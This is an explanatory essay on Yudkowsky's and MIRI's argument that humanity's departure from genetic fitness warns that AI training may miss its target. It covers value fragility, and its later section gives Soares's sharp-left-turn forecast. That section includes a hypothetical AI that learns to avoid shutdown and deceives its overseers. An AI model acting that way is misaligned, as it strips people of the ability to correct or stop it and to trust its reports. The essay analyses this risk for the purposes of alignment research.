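# How Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI read humanity's departure from evolution as a warning about AI

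## Why people do not pursue genetic fitness: Yudkowsky's essays of 2007

Natural selection is the process by which gene variants that lead to more copies of themselves grow more common over the generations. A variant that makes its bearers wiser or happier spreads no faster unless it also leads to more copies. Yet humans, who evolved through this process, use condoms, adopt strangers' children and eat sweets that shorten their lives. One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that if a process that selected for one thing for so long produced creatures who want other things, engineers who train an AI toward a goal may also end up with a system that pursues a different one.

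Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out the argument in a series of blog essays. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose president is Nate Soares. MIRI holds that AI development should stop until researchers know how to align smarter-than-human systems with human values. Yudkowsky and Soares warned general readers of the danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

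The comparison is between natural selection and the way engineers make current AI systems. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Gradient descent is the training method in which a computer works out which small change to each number would improve the network's score, makes those changes, and repeats the process. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the network learns by gradient descent to predict very large amounts of mostly human text. Nobody writes the inner workings of a trained network by hand, just as nobody wrote those of humans.

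Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its gene variants compared with others, counting copies that relatives carry. For example, say a woman inherited a rare variant from her mother, who had one copy of it and one ordinary version of the gene. Her sister had a 1/2 chance of inheriting it too. Each of the woman's children will carry the variant with probability 1/2, and each of her sister's children with probability 1/4 (1/2 × 1/2). If the variant leads the woman to forgo one child so that her sister can raise three more, it loses half a copy on average and gains three quarters, so it spreads. The sister's probability of 1/2 applies only to variants that differ between people. Yudkowsky points out that humans share 95% of their genes with chimpanzees, but this doesn't make chimpanzees our close kin, because selection works on differences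 within a breeding population.

### The screwdriver and the taste bud

On 11 November 2007 Yudkowsky posted *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay that expands on a sentence from a chapter by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides in *The Adapted Mind* (1992): "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." A fitness-maximizer would work out which available act would leave the most copies of its genes, and do it. An adaptation-executer acts on drives that helped its ancestors reproduce, without aiming at reproduction itself. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman who salts her eggs. They think the right question is what liking for salt she inherited and how it suited people who had to find salt in the wild, not how salting the eggs raises her fitness.

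Yudkowsky thinks this mistake is easy to make because people read a maker's purpose into the product. A designer meant a Phillips screwdriver to turn screws, but the tool will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the intention exists only in the designer's mind. Talk of "purpose" here confuses four things: the screwdriver's shape, cause, consequence and meaning. Only the shape is in the screwdriver itself. The cause is a mind that pictured a screw and a turning handle. The consequence may be something nobody pictured, such as a cut hand. The meaning depends on who is holding the screwdriver, since a murderer may buy it as a weapon and a child may use it as a chisel.

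A taste bud can be analyzed the same way, though it had no designer. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and had children, until everyone had the variant after what Yudkowsky jokingly specifies as 2,763 generations. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reward circuits, so that eating one sweet thing makes a person want another. Its consequence in a rich country today may be that a person eats chocolate, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children, which is the reverse of the pattern that produced the taste bud. Selection has not had time to respond. Yudkowsky leaves the meaning of eating chocolate to each person's moral philosophy. He likes the taste, wishes chocolate did less harm, and would accept a redesign of either the chocolate or his own biochemistry.

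He also wrote that a scoop of ice cream holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. That claim later needed correcting, but his argument does not depend on it. He also rejects the formula that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a band of hunter-gatherers, because hunter-gatherers had no chocolate and because nobody today asks themselves what would have spread their genes back then either.

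### How one criterion became many desires

Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky gave his answer to why selection, which rewards only gene copies, did not produce minds that want only gene copies. The word "godshatter" comes from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where it refers to what happens when a vastly greater mind crams its thoughts into a human brain. Yudkowsky first describes how creatures that wanted only gene copies would behave. They would have sex only to conceive. They would eat because they had concluded that reproduction requires food, and would stop eating sweets once sweets became harmful. Women past childbearing would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they consumed more than they contributed.

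Some people object that a creature that sought only fitness would starve because it felt no hunger. Yudkowsky replies that it would eat if it knew it would otherwise starve. He makes the same argument about curiosity: a creature that knew how often aimless inquiry had paid off for its ancestors would inquire. So such a creature is possible in principle, but it would need a great deal of knowledge. Biologists worked out the concept of inclusive fitness, and causes of reproductive success such as costly signaling, only within about the last century. Without that knowledge, the creature would fail badly at maximizing its fitness, so it would have to be born with the concept and a large set of strategies for increasing it.

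Yudkowsky disagrees here with Tooby and Cosmides, the source of his slogan, who thought it probably impossible for any computational system to have a goal like leaving as many offspring as possible. The disagreement matters for reasoning from people to AI, because if no mind could hold fitness as a goal, its absence in humans is little evidence about which goals a machine could hold. On Yudkowsky's account, a mind could have held that goal, but selection did not produce one that did.

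Yudkowsky argues that people do not pursue genetic fitness because animals learned from reward for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant results. No early brain could foresee that sugary food in autumn turns to fat, that the fat carries an animal through the winter, and that the survivor mates in spring and has young in summer. But an animal that found the food pleasant ate it anyway. The pleasure came right after eating, so the animal could learn from it, even though eating the food aided reproduction only on average and over the long run. Over time, evolution added similar rewards for building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex.

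When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the rewards their brains already had, because selection keeps small changes that help immediately and cannot rewrite a whole design at once. An engineer would have removed the old rewards, entered "fatty foods and sex usually improve your fitness" as a fact, and left the rest to reasoning. People therefore put great ingenuity into getting food, sex and status without thinking about copying their genes, and when some worked out how to have sex without pregnancy, their desire for sex gave them no reason not to. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a "quine". Yudkowsky writes that selection's criterion did not successfully quine, since selecting for the single standard of fitness produced "a thousand shards of desire" instead of a desire for fitness.

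He reasons here from how selection works in general and offers no evidence about ancient brains, so the history is a reconstruction, though a plausible one. He names two causes for the outcome: evolution is stupid in an absolute sense, and the first brains were too limited to use anything except short-term desires. Both belong to the history of life on Earth. An engineer can stop and redesign, and pretraining gives a language model a large stock of human concepts before anyone trains it toward a particular goal. Whether a machine's goals would splinter in the same way therefore takes further argument, which the essay does not supply. (One reader complained at the time that Yudkowsky kept returning to evolution when people wanted his thoughts on AI.)

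Another reader, commenting under the original posting of *Thou Art Godshatter*, explained differently why people are not disgusted by condoms. Suppose men and women met on a beach once a year, and a woman could conceive only then. People descended from such meetings, the reader argued, would find contraception revolting. Our real ancestors had sex often and had no condoms, so a cruder drive worked well enough. This explanation fits Yudkowsky's account, but it attributes the missing disgust partly to the conditions under which selection worked, and less to selection's stupidity. It implies that drives track genetic fitness about as closely as past circumstances required.

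Yudkowsky does not regret that people don't pursue genetic fitness. "And this is well, I think, though I'm a human who says so," he writes, and asks whether anyone would rather fill a billion galaxies with maximally efficient replicators. He grants that evolution also produced the tastes that make him find that prospect dull, but answers, "So what?" Some readers expected descendants who do maximize fitness to outbreed everyone else eventually, and one asked why our point of view should then count for more than theirs. Yudkowsky allowed that another billion years of selection might produce such creatures. Who gets to judge the outcome became a main subject of his essays over the next two years.

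### The dispute over adaptive lag

The taste bud is an example of what biologists call adaptive lag, a mismatch between an organism's behavior and the selection pressures it now faces. All organisms have some adaptive lag because selection takes time. Many evolutionary psychologists hold that modern humans have an unusual amount, because our minds evolved for the Stone Age and we now live in a world of cars and supermarkets. Laland and Brown, in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (2006), deny that humans have an unusual amount.

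Laland and Brown begin their case with the fact that people alter their surroundings to suit themselves. Clothes, fires and air conditioning keep skin temperature roughly what it always was, even in cold countries. When these alterations create a new problem, culture usually deals with it. Measles and typhoid spread in crowded towns, for example, and townspeople eventually built drains and treated their water. When culture fails, genes change, and they change faster than biologists once thought. Yam growers in West Africa cleared forest, and mosquitoes bred in the water that collected in the clearings. The sickle-cell variant then became more common because a single copy protects against malaria. Laland and Brown calculate from a review of selection in 62 species that a typical measured rate would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans.

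They concede Yudkowsky's example. The taste for salt, fat and sugar does lag, they write, but it is an exception. They do not concede contraception, and they call the supposed break between adaptive behavior and reproductive success mostly an unproven assumption. Their chief evidence is the growth of the human population since farming began. If modern behavior were largely maladaptive, they reason, the population would shrink, and nobody expected that for the foreseeable future.

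Forecasters now expect the world's population to fall. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, find that humanity has probably dropped below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population steady, for the first time in its history. According to Red Star News's Chinese report *New Study* (2026), they forecast that world population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the United Nations forecast in 2024 that it would peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The United Nations' own figures already put 131 of 237 countries and areas below 2.1 births per woman, as Space Daily reported in *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026). The ten thousand years of population growth still support Laland and Brown's position, since human drives plainly served gene copying well through enormous changes in environment. But by their own test, their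 position is weaker now than when they wrote.

Parents who have few children and provide for them richly might leave more descendants in the long run, so low fertility alone does not prove maladaptation. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (2016) reports that many evolutionary demographers have argued this, and another review from the same year, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, treated the matter as unresolved. According to *When parental care hurts* (2025), evolutionary social scientists now largely agree that very low fertility no longer maximizes fitness. The paper explains that parental feelings evolved when children took few resources to raise, often died young and gained little from extra investment. All three conditions have reversed, and parents respond by investing heavily in one or two children.

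Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on people being poorly matched to modern life. Laland and Brown could be right about every modern city and people would still be adaptation-executers, because a creature can suit its surroundings without seeking fitness. Laland and Brown's own example of the earthworm shows this. Earthworms have bodies suited to life in water, but they thrive on land because their burrowing changes the soil so that they can draw water from it. They have no aims regarding their genes. Evolutionary psychologists had separated the question of whether a creature suits its surroundings from the question of whether it seeks fitness long before Yudkowsky wrote. *Response to Buller* quotes two of them, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, as saying in 1988 that no one takes fitness for an overriding goal in any direct sense.

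The amount of lag does matter when the argument is used as a warning. An engineer would have little to fear from drives that differ from the criterion but always lead to the same acts. The human case is alarming only if the difference shows in behavior when circumstances change, and condoms are much better evidence of that than ice cream. Laland and Brown's point that people build their world to suit themselves supports the warning here rather than weakening it, because contraception is one of the things people have arranged for themselves.

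In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares hoped nobody would dispute that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. He considered a second claim more controversial, that an AI which cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness would make a poor future. The reply *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* (2022) argued that even the first claim is untrue, because a mediocre maximizer may work through proxies, things that merely correlate with its target. The reply's author ended up confused about what a maximizer is and has since marked the essay as deprecated.

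If acting on proxies is enough to make an animal a poor fitness-maximizer, almost every animal is one, and the term no longer distinguishes anything. *Thou Art Godshatter* suggests a better test when it remarks that a true fitness-seeker would give up fatty food on learning that it no longer helped. The test is whether a creature stops pursuing a proxy once it learns that the proxy no longer serves the target. People know that condoms prevent pregnancy and usually buy them for that reason, so they fail this test.

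## Whether the departure was good, and by whose standard: the essays of 2008 and 2009

Most people who learn that humans do not pursue genetic fitness are glad, because love and music seem better things to want than gene copies. This suggests a hopeful argument by analogy, that because humans' departure from the criterion that shaped them went well, an AI's departure from what its makers want may go well too.

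The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel have defended something close to this. The blog post *value deathism* quotes both. Hanson finds it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to deviate from ours as ours did from our ancestors', and Goertzel expects human values to go on changing alongside AI. They compare this change to our departure from earlier people's values rather than from natural selection, which makes the view easier to accept. One reader of the post remarked that earlier generations condemned lending at interest, and would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy. That change is an improvement by the ancestors' standards as well as ours, whereas contraception is not an improvement by the standard of gene copying, however much anyone learns about it.

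The post replies that if values change, the future will fall short by our values, and that a slow change can end in the same loss as a sudden one. It compares people who accept the loss to people who think death is unavoidable and so persuade themselves that it is desirable. This is a fair warning against confusing what is hard to prevent with what is good, but it does not address the optimist's evidence that one large departure has already happened and turned out well.

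### Values that approve of themselves

Yudkowsky took up that evidence in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue published on 17 July 2008. A questioner is amazed that a process as cruel as natural selection produced creatures capable of love, and an answerer keeps naming causes. Mothers love their children because the children share their genes, and they love adopted children because people are adaptation-executers. Friendship benefited hunter-gatherers, who dealt with the same people repeatedly and gained by returning favors. Gandhi is harder to explain. The answerer suggests that people evolved to argue about what the group should do, and that this ability, combined with empathy, a sense of fairness and a taste for simple principles, led some of them to conclude that one should hurt nobody. The questioner objects that such a story could explain any behavior. The objection is sound,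 but Yudkowsky's main argument requires only that Gandhi's conduct had some ordinary cause.

The questioner then says that humans are at least far nicer than evolution, which lets elephants starve when they run out of teeth and does nothing to dull a dying gazelle's pain. The questioner finds it remarkable that such a process produced minds that praise love and not hate. The answerer replies that anyone who says this is judging human values by human values, and is marveling that "your values coincide with themselves." Seeing a coincidence requires imagining a "ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind that holds no values and yet prefers love. Arguments from first principles don't help, because each relies on a further value, such as complexity or a higher meaning in life, which the ghost would not hold either.

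Humans' approval of the values evolution gave them is hardly evidence about whether processes that create minds tend to create good ones. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first, and humans would probably approve of their own values whether such processes usually produce good minds or bad ones.

People do not approve of everything they inherited from evolution. Readers of Yudkowsky's blog pointed out that many people would gladly be rid of their hatred of outsiders, for example. But they are still relying on other human values when they condemn that hatred.

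Yudkowsky denies that any of this makes love less precious. He says he enjoys flowers no less for knowing that people find them beautiful partly because healthy flowers were a sign of fertile land. The questioner finally proposes to call the origin of love a moral miracle instead of a physical one. The answerer agrees, but says it is a miracle only from the perspective of the morality that evolution produced. Love could only have begun from something that was not love. The gift of the title, which natural selection could not have intended, is that later generations will be able to say they love because parents who loved created them that way.

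The table below applies this reasoning to two events. The AI in it is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is more paperclips. It is the standard example of a capable mind with worthless goals.

| Event | By genetic fitness | By human values | By the AI's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent contraception | Bad: fewer gene copies | Good: people can have sex without having children | Indifferent, unless it affects the supply of paperclips |
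| The AI replaces humanity | Bad: no more human gene copies | Bad: nearly everything people care about ends | Good: more paperclips |

Contraception, in the first row, is good by the values of humans, the creatures that evolution made. The matching entry in the second row is the one under the AI's values, and "good" there should not reassure people. The optimist mistakenly expects "good" under human values in the second row because it appears there in the first.

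The table depends on an assumption about what the AI wants. An AI that shared most human values would have a much better entry in the human column, and the dialogue doesn't rule out such an AI. The dialogue therefore removes a reason to be hopeful about AI, but it doesn't show that we should expect a bad outcome.

### What one missing value would cost

Yudkowsky explained his fear in *Value is Fragile* on 29 January 2009. He holds that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals in detail, along with the "metamorals" people use to revise them. He says this conclusion relies on about three quarters of his posts on the blog, and the essay illustrates the conclusion more than it proves it.

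Each of his illustrations removes one thing from an otherwise human set of values, and the first removes boredom. A mind without it might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky argues that trying new things is useful only up to a point, so an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition, though many people expect it to. A newcomer to a town does well to try several restaurants and then keep going back to the best one. Most possible maximizers would likewise explore for as long as it was useful and then repeat their best option forever. Novelty had instrumental value for human ancestors, meaning that it led to other things they needed. Selection turned it into a terminal value, something people want for its own sake, but an AI that never acquired that value would have no reason to miss it.

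Next he imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It would feel that it had made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. The last case is a mind that makes real discoveries but has no subjective experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He also says that losing some values would leave much of the rest intact, but that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin everything.

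He expected some readers to call this provincial. They hold what participants in the debate call cosmopolitan values: they want minds very unlike ours to flourish, and would happily leave the galaxy to them. Yudkowsky says he wants that too, and would welcome strange beings whose lives he could never understand. But the wish to see many kinds of mind flourish is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximizer does not have it. (He and Soares answered people who welcome replacement by AI again in their 2025 book.)

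### Products and sums

Whether losing one value ruins a whole future depends on how values combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of five values: consciousness, enjoyment, variety, contact with reality, and freedom. The scores in this table are invented.

| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 for four, 0.1 for variety | 0.74 | 0.07 |
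| 0.9 for four, 0 for variety | 0.72 | 0 |

If worth is the sum or average of five equally weighted things, losing variety completely removes a fifth of it, but if worth is their product, the same loss reduces it to zero. Small errors also lower a product more than an average. For example, twenty scores of 0.9 have an average of 0.9 but a product of about 0.12.

*Value is Fragile* contains no such formula, but its examples amount to judgments that worth behaves like a mathematical product, at least for variety, contact with reality and consciousness. The case for consciousness is the most convincing, because enjoyment seems to require someone who enjoys. The case for variety is easier to dispute. Someone who thinks a billion years of one blissful experience are a billion times as good as one year of it is adding up the value of each year, and no fact about evolution shows that this is wrong.

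*On the fragility of values* uses a toy model in which worth equals the lowest of a hundred scores for things like friendship, love and autonomy. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI may let it fall to nothing, and the result is terrible. According to the essay, the values are fairly robust once all hundred are in the formula. In this model, an AI that gives every human value slightly the wrong weight is much less dangerous than one that lacks a single value.

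The philosopher William MacAskill also treats worth as a product of factors in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on how to improve the long-run future. In the essay that develops the idea, he and Fin Moorhouse draw each factor's score independently and at random between 0 and 1. The expected score for each factor is 1/2, so the expected product of *N* factors is (1/2)^*N*. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and the best one in a thousand reach about 0.48.

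Those figures depend heavily on the factors being independent. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high. Independence is doubtful for AI in particular, because a system that picks up one human value from human text may well pick up others.

MacAskill shares Yudkowsky's worry about futures in which human values lose control, but he also worries about futures in which they keep it. He and Moorhouse argue that inheritance from human morals is far from enough, because even a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace could lose most of its possible worth through one mistake that its inhabitants never notice. The inhabitants might keep conscious digital minds as property, for example, or fill space with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge were what mattered.

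MacAskill thinks this changes what people should work on. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then reach 10% of the best possible value, figures he says are close to his own views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best possible value (0.2 × 0.1), and perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9). He still ranks the two kinds of work about equally, because the second is probably harder to make progress on. The comparison also depends on the odds of survival. At a 5% chance, closer to what a pessimist about AI might say, removing the risk would add 9.5% and perfecting the surviving futures would add 4.5%.

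### Whether humanity was lucky

Hanson commented under *Value is Fragile* that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with its conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values became unlikely only after humans. This is hard for Yudkowsky to answer because if only a tiny range of possible values is worthwhile, it seems strange that natural selection produced values within it by accident, and if the range is large, an AI's values might fall within it too.

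Yudkowsky referred him to the argument that the moral miracle is not really a miracle, because people use their own values when they look back on the winding path that led to those values and call it fortunate. Another reader said that evolution was very unlikely to produce exactly these values, but that a species with some set of values will tend to like them.

This deals with luck, but it doesn't settle how many other minds would meet a standard that people based on human values after the fact. A commenter in the thread gave rough odds. They rated the chance that an evolved alien species would have something like pleasure and pain as high, because natural selection can produce learning from reward more easily than reasoning about consequences. They rated a human kind of boredom as medium and a sense of humor as low. For a paperclip maximizer, the ratings were medium, low and low. A reader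 complained that the supporting arguments were missing. The odds also assumed an AI that grew out of self-improving code or that careless programmers pushed past some threshold of competence, and neither describes a network that began by learning to predict human text.

If evolved aliens would probably feel pleasure and pain, the essay's thesis is too strong as written. A later reader made this point with octopuses, whose lives the reader valued less than human lives but more than paperclips. The reader suggested a weaker thesis, that an AI's goals will look more arbitrary than those of aliens, because natural selection at least shaped the aliens' goals as it shaped ours. The reader then asked how far the likeness between natural selection and AI training weakens even that thesis. This is an awkward question for anyone who argues from evolution to AI, because if the two processes are alike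 enough for training to miss its target, the same likeness may lead training to produce something that people would value.

### Whether evolution lost anything

One reader of the essay thought human values were not worth preserving in such detail. The reader compared them to the 8,000-part function that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used to evaluate positions. If those parts were thrown away, the reader argued, engineers who knew the aim was to win at chess could build an equally good set. On this view, human values are also details of implementation that serve some other aim. Another reader replied by imagining a Deep Blue that took joy in the 8,000 parts for their own sake, whether or not it won. Losing them would be a disaster for that machine, and it would have no reason to care what its programmers had been aiming at.

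The reply is right about humans, and it bears on a common complaint about the comparison, that evolution has no stake in the outcome. Natural selection is not a person and loses nothing when a couple uses a condom, so the genetic fitness column in the table of the two events records a score that nobody cares about. But this makes the optimist's position worse, because humanity's departure from fitness wronged nobody, whereas an AI that departed from human values could take away things that people do care about. The warning that training may miss its target requires only that the resulting creature want something different from what the process selects for, which can happen whether or not the process has a stake.

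### Moral realism

Yudkowsky assumes that every judgment that something is good depends on somebody's values. Moral realists hold instead that some things are good whatever anyone thinks. A realist could say that humans did improve on natural selection, perhaps because reasoning brought them closer to moral truth, and that a more intelligent AI might get closer still. The answerer in the dialogue calls this "too much coincidence". If people like flowers because of their link to fertile land, it would be a coincidence if their taste also matched a standard of beauty that exists independently of them.

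Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain it with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. A person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave them a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has good grounds for it. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection undermines our moral beliefs in a similar way, since there is no reason to think knowing moral truths helped anyone reproduce.

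Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, and some critics say they would discredit far too many other beliefs. If the arguments succeed against realism, human values would be unjustified, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give those values to an AI. Street avoids this problem by holding that moral facts depend on the attitudes of the people who make moral judgments, so a different evolutionary history would have led to different moral facts. Yudkowsky's reply to the optimist depends on something like her view, or at least on realism being false or of no help.

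Moral realism probably helps little here. Even if moral truths exist, an AI would have to discover them and then care about them. Humans show at most that creatures who already have empathy and a sense of fairness can sometimes do both. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's outlook as "deep atheism", a refusal to trust either nature or bare intelligence to be good. A realist who expects intelligence to lead to goodness needs a reason that the human case does not supply. The worry about fragility also does not require realism to be false. MacAskill leans toward realist language, but says that an antirealist can usually read "correct" as "what I would prefer after ideal reflection".

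### Fragility among humans

In another essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith presses the objection that if slightly different values lead to worthless futures, other people's values may threaten a person as much as a machine's do. The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen starts with two sets of values that agree well about ordinary options. That agreement may break down when a very powerful agent with one set of values searches a far larger range of options for the one it values most. Someone with the other set should then expect the agent's choice to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

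That argument applies to people as well as machines. Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future include repeating the best experience forever and living in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions, but some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with either. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, agree about most everyday choices. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person could trust only their present self, since reading a book or falling in love might change them slightly.

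Carlsmith does not attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky or accept it himself. He expects a great many people would do far better than paperclips. If so, a future can still have worth despite some differences in values, and people who fear AI have to say how large a difference is too large. One answer is that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Humans share bodies, genes and a brain design that no AI has, which is a good reason to expect them to differ less in values from one another than from an AI. But this doesn't show that the line between tolerable and ruinous differences falls between humans and machines.

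He suggests that the danger depends largely on the assumption that one agent takes control of everything and then optimizes without limit. People with different values live together partly because none of them can do that, so he thinks the problem is as much about the balance of power as about values. This does not reassure him much, because if several AIs with worthless goals held nearly all the power, they might bargain with one another and still have no reason to bargain with humans.

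## The 2022 forecast that AI abilities will outrun alignment, and the dispute over it

A mind with worthless goals does little harm unless it is also very capable. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares forecast that some AI will start to work well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and become able to threaten the whole world more or less alone. He expects its alignment to fail at the same point, so that it no longer pursues what its makers intend. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

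He argues from human history. Evolution never selected people for rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon. But once people could work out how eating helped them pass on their genes, they did not start eating for that reason. They would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations of genetic fitness.

### Why abilities converge and goals do not

Soares explains the difference by arguing that many different tasks reward the same habits of thought, much as the same rules of addition apply to apples, sheep and money. Accurate beliefs and good plans help both a system learning to play a game and one learning to design a bridge. Soares pictures effective thinking as a well that training slides into from many starting points. But he calls the mind's goal a "free parameter" because it can take any value while everything else works equally well, so a mind that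 maximizes paperclips and one that loves humanity would need the same knowledge of steel.

Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2022, in a passage that Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. When a system has a false belief, its predictions come out wrong and gradient descent corrects the belief. Gradient descent does not similarly correct a goal that leads to the right behavior in every training situation but the wrong behavior elsewhere.

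Soares adds that growing ability will work against the restraints engineers have trained into a system. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with its reasoning about how to reach its goal.

He illustrates this with an invented company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems readily pursue an objective that the staff describe in English. OpenMind trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly alone. They also learn to answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the left turn. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely,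 as OpenMind trained it to, because that is part of thinking accurately. But its training to accept shutdown does not carry over, so it begins to avoid shutdown and deceives the staff when that is useful.

The story illustrates the forecast but is not separate evidence for it. The free parameter shows that a capable mind could have almost any goal, but not that training will leave it with a bad one. Soares says he is summarizing his belief in a leap, not arguing for it. He grants that engineers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee these problems and adjust how they train AI. He considers alignment a normal scientific problem of a kind people have solved before, but is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard parts.

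He said in advance that if a language model answered moral questions as well as it answers other questions, he would not take this as much evidence about whether alignment is hard. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees this as no reason to think that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more likely to discard its hunger and eat purely for reproductive fitness. He expects AI systems to improve on many measures of alignment before the turn, and expects this to give people false reassurance.

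A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, though he cannot say what the thresholds are and only hopes to recognize them. A superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would convince him if it arrived without a left turn, but too late to matter. He admits that, inconveniently for his view, people already have most of the early evidence he expects, so those who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. His argument therefore depends unusually heavily on the human case, the main evidence he offers.

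### Whether humans departed from fitness at all

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, denies that the human case is a failure. He scores a species roughly by how many copies of its genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1 and an extinct species scores 0, humans score more than 10,000. He argues that Soares is criticizing one detail of evolution's design when only the score matters. Cannell also says that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, and we don't. (We would also find no ruins if no earlier species had become that intelligent.) And some people deliberately seek many descendants, so if everyone else stopped having children, the genes of those people would become more common.

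Readers objected that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more children, but once it is widespread it reduces everyone's births by a fifth. If women without it would otherwise have had 2 surviving children each, they now have 1.6 and carriers 1.76. The gene keeps spreading as the population shrinks, and nothing in the process stops this before the species dies out. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure. One objector replied that nearly all selection happens between genes within a population. The objector added that anyone can make a search look successful by declaring afterward that its most extreme result was the target.

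The objectors are right about how selection works, but Cannell's comparison is still some evidence against the claim that a creature with the wrong goals must preserve none of what its maker was selecting for. The human population has grown for a long time, which is a counterexample to that claim even if forecasters now expect the growth to end.

In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace writes that natural selection in its broadest sense favors whatever comes into existence and lasts, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains as well as genes. People may not have as many children as they could, but they have a decent chance of spreading to other galaxies, which would be a huge success by that standard. This offers little reassurance about AI, because staying in existence helps with almost any goal. A paperclip maximizer that wiped out humanity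 and filled the galaxy would also do very well by the same standard.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay written after Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, objects to their idea of a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people may care about passing on some of their traits but not about genes specifically. The essay replies that selection works on heritable traits, not on molecules. An animal could easily pack extra copies of its DNA into every cell, but it would leave no more offspring and so gain no fitness. Most people want the future to contain many people like themselves, which the essay treats as close to wanting what selection favors.

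In his 2022 essay on whether humans maximize fitness, Soares tests what people want by imagining an offer to kill you now and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A true fitness-maximizer would consider this close to the best possible offer, but most people would be appalled. Soares says he would gladly accept if the replacement instead pursued what he himself would want after ideal reflection, so fear of death alone does not explain his refusal. He would also refuse a gentler offer that left him alive but replaced his enjoyment of beautiful things with a calculating module that served his genes equally well, with his attractiveness to mates adjusted to make up for any loss. He also asks whether parents would think nearly everything of value was lost if their children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

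The point about traits does weaken the first version of the offer, since a machine that only copies DNA would not spread anyone's traits. But the offer can easily be changed so that the replacement raises as many healthy children with your traits as it can, and most people would still refuse. Byrnes gives an example that requires no science fiction. If people explicitly wanted genetic fitness, he argues, men would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. Sperm donation passes on traits as well as DNA, yet few men consider it a great opportunity.

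So humans have done well by some measures of reproductive success without making it their aim. Soares's argument depends only on their not having made it their aim, and on some reason to think that a mind's behavior departs further from the criterion it was selected for as the mind gains options. He is not reassured that natural selection wants nothing, because a powerful AI might regard human wishes as equally incoherent.

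### Genomes and brains

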